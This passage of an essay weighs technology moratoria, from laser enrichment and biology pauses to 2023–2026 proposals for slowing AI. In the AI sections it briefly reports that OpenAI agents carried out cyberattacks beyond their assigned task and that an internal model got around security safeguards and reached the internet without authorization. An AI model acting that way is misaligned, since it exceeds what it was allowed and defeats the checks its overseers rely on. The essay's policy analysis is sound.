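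He also warns that a badly designed pause could increase the transition risk. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance suddenly when the pause ended, before anyone had time to get used to weaker systems. Work might also move into secret military programmes. In the third case, a 20-year pause with these effects could easily leave the transition more dangerous than it was at the start.

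### Whether later technology makes the world safer

The long-run case against stopping technology depends on later technology reducing the risk that would remain if we stopped. The record so far gives little support for this. Ord estimates that the total risk this century is about 1,700 times the risk from natural disasters, and he attributes nearly all the difference to human activity.

Technology has reduced some dangers. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour, which showed that people could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. But Ord estimated the risk from asteroids and comets at only one in a million this century, so removing it would hardly change the total risk.

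Nuclear war matters more, and it is hard to see what invention would help. Bostrom himself uses nuclear weapons as his example of a danger that protective technology may never remove. A better missile shield could even make war more likely, because a country that expects to block retaliation has less to fear from striking first.

The physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe (*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, 2024). Some might be harmless in a world that had prepared for them. For instance, a pathogen can't do much in a population that is already immune. The order in which people develop technologies therefore matters. But Nielsen also considers "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people had invented. One possibility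 is a machine that copies itself using whatever materials it finds.

A dominant recipe would violate Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption that people can always make themselves safer by giving up extra consumption. The two economists acknowledge that if people can't do this, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. In the original 2020 version, Aschenbrenner also acknowledged that an eventual catastrophe might be unavoidable if the risk grew quickly with the economy and research became much less productive.

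Advanced AI might be an exception because it could make everything else safer. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence with human aims would help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Nielsen replies that even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous in the wrong hands, because the underlying problem is how much power it gives its user. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a world in which AI runs the economy and its side effects damage the environment people depend on. In one version, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly risk of extinction, so growth would make the world steadily more dangerous. On a Kuznets curve, the risk would eventually fall as the economy grew.

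Nobody yet knows which of these is right, so the drop from 0.1 to 0.001 per cent in the first case is a hope. That hope might be reasonable for pandemics, since faster vaccines and cleaner indoor air would protect against many pathogens, but it is much harder to defend for nuclear war.

The risk of catastrophe wouldn't stay constant if technology stopped advancing. *Safe stasis fallacy* calls it a mistake to assume that society will stay the same if technology does. More countries could build nuclear weapons from existing designs, and more laboratories could buy DNA synthesizers. But people could also reduce the risk without inventing anything. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 to roughly 12,000, mainly because of treaties and the end of the Cold War.

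Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result that stagnation makes catastrophe certain depends on the risk staying constant while technology is frozen. If better politics halved the frozen world's 0.1 per cent annual risk every century, its chance of never having a man-made catastrophe would be about 87 per cent, which is better than taking a 20 per cent transition risk. If the spread of existing weapons doubled the annual risk every century instead, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for even the next 300 years would be 36 per cent.

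## Temporary and partial moratoria

A world that stopped all technological development would keep its existing weapons and give up any new inventions that might protect people from them. A partial moratorium can avoid this problem because it holds back a dangerous technology while other research, including work on protection, continues.

### Holding back one technology

Bostrom rejects halting all technological development because it is unrealistic and would mean giving up a great deal, but both objections are weak against a halt in one narrow field. Only specialists in that field would have to stop, and the world would lose only what their work might have produced.

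Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs and most reactors need. Enrichment plants usually raise that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Engineers can instead tune a laser so that only the uranium-235 absorbs its light, which lets them separate it from the rest. A laser plant might be small enough to hide. The technology would also make nuclear electricity slightly cheaper, but Bostrom doubts that this would make up for the danger.

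Bostrom defends this kind of choice with the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that protection arrives first. If it can't arrive first, it should at least follow soon after. The principle is compatible with his technological completion conjecture, because it only changes the order in which technologies arrive.

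Suppose a method of making a deadly pathogen will be available in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen. Each year in between carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, so the total risk is about 10 per cent. If funders delay the method by three years and bring the vaccine forward by one, the gap shrinks to one year and the risk to 2 per cent. A ten-year halt to all research would delay both inventions equally and leave the five-year gap unchanged.

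Bostrom would also avoid work on biological weapons and on any geoengineering that a single person could carry out. He would put more effort into detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes. But he admits that for some weapons, protection may be much harder to develop than the weapon, in which case a delay would only postpone the danger.

Governments haven't followed this advice even in the case he considers fairly obvious. The American Physical Society asked the US nuclear regulator to assess the proliferation risk of new enrichment plants before licensing them. The regulator licensed a laser enrichment plant in 2012 and later rejected the request. Nobody built that plant, but the company behind the technology completed a large-scale test in 2025.

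### Lions and lambs

In his essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that nobody could hold back dangerous technologies for long without holding back others too. He had helped design the atomic bomb and had recently joined the US Atomic Energy Commission when Fortune published the essay.

He argued that useful and harmful techniques are so close together everywhere that people can never "separate the lions from the lambs". Anyone who learned to control the climate for good purposes would also know how to use that control in war. Attempts to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade. He thought that, in the long run, people could stop a dangerous technology only by ending all technological progress.

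He also thought that a ban would have to apply worldwide, because anyone who broke it would gain a military advantage. But a world with an authority able to enforce such a ban would already have solved its international problems. People would accept the limits only after the disasters they feared had happened.

If von Neumann was right, partial moratoria are useless in the long run, and only a general standstill would work. But the ban on chemical weapons has lasted almost thirty years. Governments couldn't separate good chemistry from bad, so they banned particular products and uses rather than the chemistry itself.

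His argument is also about separating the benefits from the dangers permanently. Someone who only wants a vaccine to arrive before a pathogen might need only the five or ten years he thought possible. Bostrom doesn't need to separate them at all with laser enrichment. He would give up cheaper reactor fuel along with easier bombs, because the fuel isn't worth much. Giving up both is much harder with AI, where the same system can find a software flaw for people who want to fix it and for people who want to exploit it, and where both the benefits and the dangers could be enormous.

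### Seeing the danger in advance

People can hold back dangerous research only if they recognize it before it succeeds. In Bostrom's original metaphor they can't recognize it, because nobody sees a ball's colour until it is out of the urn. He therefore suggests giving the balls different textures, which offer clues to their colours, and joining some of them with elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along.

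In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković still thinks Bostrom treats invention as too random. Engineers develop and test a technology in steps, and each step normally builds on something they already understand. He therefore wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, and mark the branches that lead somewhere dangerous. He compares a good map to a mechanic's knowledge of a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines may think a repair hopeless, but a mechanic knows which parts have probably failed.

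Ćirković offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. Bostrom's elastic bands already stand for links between inventions, so the two differ mainly over how much anyone could learn about those links in advance. Ćirković admits that the space of possible technologies may seem too complex to map, but thinks the burden of proof is on the sceptics. That is a good reason to fund the research, but a government can't base a ban on a map that doesn't exist yet. A good map could also help people looking for a weapon.

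People sometimes see a danger early. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms can split. Biologists have recently given an even earlier warning about mirror life. This is one of four cases in which scientists or governments have tried to stop a line of biological research.

### Four moratoria in biology

**Recombinant DNA.** In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. The American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they all did.

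The pause ended after about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments. It is hard to credit the pause with preventing any harm, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg had feared, and American officials relaxed the rules within a few years. But it delayed research very little, and by 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. The pause also had no effect on the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which was beginning to apply the new genetics at about the same time.

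**Gain-of-function research.** Some virologists give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve. In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health stopped 21 projects but later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals.

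Nobody can say whether any of the stopped projects would have caused an outbreak. If one would have, the pause was worth far more than the research it delayed, but the absence of an accident doesn't show this, since most such experiments end safely. The pause covered only research funded by the US government, and officials had trouble deciding which experiments it included. In 2016 they decided it didn't cover experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan that were partly funded by an American grant. The review did not settle the matter, since President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025.

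**Heritable human gene editing.** In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Three years later He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist in Shapiro's example, announced that he had created some. In 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists proposed that countries ban the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and then each decide whether to allow it. Governments never adopted the proposal as a joint moratorium, but Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that about 75 countries already prohibited heritable editing.

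Nobody has publicly claimed another such birth since He's experiment, although American start-ups have raised money to study embryo editing. The restraint has probably spared some children harmful mutations, because current methods can change DNA in unintended places. It has done little to prevent a catastrophe, since one edited child doesn't endanger anyone else.

**Mirror life.** Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, and nearly all life uses the same form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it. If it spread, it could cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants.

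The group thought that building such a bacterium would take at least another decade, and recommended that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe. Some members had been working towards a mirror cell themselves and stopped. This moratorium has no end date, and it is too early to say whether it has prevented anything, but it shows that people can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology long before anyone can build it. It also avoids some of the trouble that von Neumann expected, because chemists can make individual mirror molecules for medicines without making a living cell. Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Some want to halt before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, while others think that is too early.

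Restraint was easier with recombinant DNA and mirror life than it is with AI, because few laboratories could do the work and nobody was yet making money from it. Many organizations can develop AI, and some already make money from it.

### Calls to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, one of the signers, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

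The institute's October 2025 statement has a narrower target but no time limit. RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* explains that it calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that people can develop it safely and the public widely consents. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, wrote the article and signed the statement, along with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people. He thinks every government could support the ban, because no state gains from a technology that nobody can control. But a government that believed it could control superintelligence would expect to gain a great deal from it.

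People building AI then began to call for a slowdown themselves. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he had become more worried because AI was starting to help build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

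Amodei made clear that he didn't want to halt training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian ones. In a second essay on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

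Others still want a full stop, which the campaign group PauseAI has demanded since 2023. At a public debate in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause on training the most advanced systems. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His reply repeats the enforcement argument, which applies less to a ban on large training runs than to a ban on research. The AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* that people can stop AI by targeting the chips.

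### Companies that slowed down

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. The company said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

Anthropic made a smaller change without being forced to by an incident. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei says the delay of at least six weeks will let the company better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He may extend the delay if progress is too slow. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up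 part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The company is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model more advanced than any before it. During those two weeks, researchers may use the new model for safety work but not to improve the next generation of models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

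Anthropic and Google both kept selling AI and releasing advanced models that autumn. Anthropic released two in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Google released four between mid-October and 18 November.

These pauses are evidence against the claim that a company in a race can never slow down. Anthropic's share price even rose on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after the company went public. But the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic would need eight or nine like it to gain a year, the shorter of the periods Amodei asked for. The blogger thezvi argues more broadly, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that although Anthropic hopes to set an example of responsible development that other companies will copy, it also encourages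 them to race by building ever more powerful AI.

Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) recommends slowing the release of AI instead of its development. It proposes treating AI like drugs, which companies can experiment with freely in the laboratory but have to test before selling. This would help with dangers that come from customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the incident at OpenAI, where the model that reached the internet hadn't been released.

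### What governments have required

The US government has refused to slow AI down. Trump was sceptical of the September proposals and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He did sign an executive order in June 2026. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), it requires a 30-day security review before companies release certain advanced models to the public. The order doesn't limit how fast companies develop these models.

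Amodei wants Congress to go much further and let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that is too dangerous. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait would give human researchers time to study the new model first. If a company now built a new generation every four months, and each generation depended on help from the one before, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. In practice the effect would be smaller, because older models could still help.

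OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal hours later. They want to limit how far AI can surpass human abilities, with society raising the limit in stages as safety methods improve. This would require a measure of ability that works for every company. OpenAI suggests one based on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist admits that laboratories calculate this differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The proposal also doesn't specify what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

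Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. The Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of some kind of safety law. But Trump could veto any such law, and an override would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

The table shows who could end each measure.

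| Measure | Kind | What it covers | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Call | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Companies, after at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Call | Superintelligence | Scientists and the public, if they come to agree |
| OpenAI's September pause | Company pause | Training and evaluating most of its capable models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | Company pause | Pretraining one model | Anthropic |
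| Amodei's waiting period | Proposed law | Using a new model to develop its successors | A government agency, after 60 to 90 days |
| Casar and Sanders's bill | Proposed law | Superintelligent AI | Congress, by repealing it |
| June 2026 executive order | Government order | Public release of some models | The government, after 30 days |

As of early December 2026, the United States had no law that stopped companies from training more powerful AI. Companies can't easily agree among themselves to pause, because courts might treat the agreement as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. A pause imposed by Congress would avoid the antitrust risk and would also bind companies that didn't want to join.

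### Whether a pause would backfire

Many critics expect the work to move elsewhere. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of that lead. The delay he wants, a year or two, would use up all of it unless China also slowed down or the lead grew.

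He hopes to protect the lead by restricting chip exports and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. If Chinese companies' progress depends partly on copying, they will also slow down when American companies do. But the same measures make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate, because China already suspects that American calls for one are a coordinated attempt to keep it behind. Without an agreement, a pause by the leading country can therefore gain months, but probably not years.

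Another objection is that progress will catch up when work resumes. Bostrom, for example, worries that AI could advance suddenly after a badly designed pause. If Anthropic makes up half of its six-week pause through smaller experiments, its next model will arrive only three weeks late. But whether this matters depends on what people did during the pause. Geneticists quickly made up the time they lost to the moratorium before Asilomar, and this did not matter because they now had safety rules. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, and those repairs will protect the next model however quickly the company catches up.

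A pause might also become permanent. Pauses tend to last longer than people intend. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on making bird flu more contagious, but it lasted a year. The US rule that delayed the strep A vaccine lasted more than 25 years. The ban proposed in the 2025 statement on superintelligence is more likely to become permanent than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, because scientists might never agree that superintelligence is safe. The statement's supporters could reasonably answer that the ban should then continue. An expiry date, like the one proposed for gene editing in 2019, would make a permanent pause less likely.

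Some opponents also suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to win rules that would hold back its competitors. Amodei's proposals would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, but he hasn't said where the line should be. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down, but he has a commercial interest too, because fewer new models could mean fewer orders for chips.

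### Changing the odds

A pause can only change how likely a catastrophe or a dystopia is. It doesn't create a third outcome, because people still face the dangerous technology when the pause ends. A permanent ban on one technology could remove a danger for good, but other dangerous technologies would remain.

How much such a ban achieves depends on how much of the total danger comes from that technology. On Ord's estimates, removing the risk from AI that humans can't control would cut the total risk of existential catastrophe over a century from about 17 per cent to about 7 per cent, if nothing else changed. Most of the remaining risk would come from engineered pandemics and unforeseen technologies. If AI would have helped to prevent those, the ban would achieve less. Removing the risk from nuclear war would hardly change the total, because his estimate for it is so small.

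A pause can also change the odds of a dystopia. It would make a police state less likely if governments used the time to limit their own use of AI for surveillance, but more likely if they only waited while dangerous AI became cheaper.

The length of a pause therefore matters less than what people do with it. The biologists at Asilomar outlined their rules in only a few days because they had stopped for that purpose. AI companies don't yet know how to ensure that a system much more capable than humans is reliably safe, so they can't promise to finish in seven months. They could at least state their conditions for resuming in advance and let somebody else check whether they have been met. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but it will make that decision itself.
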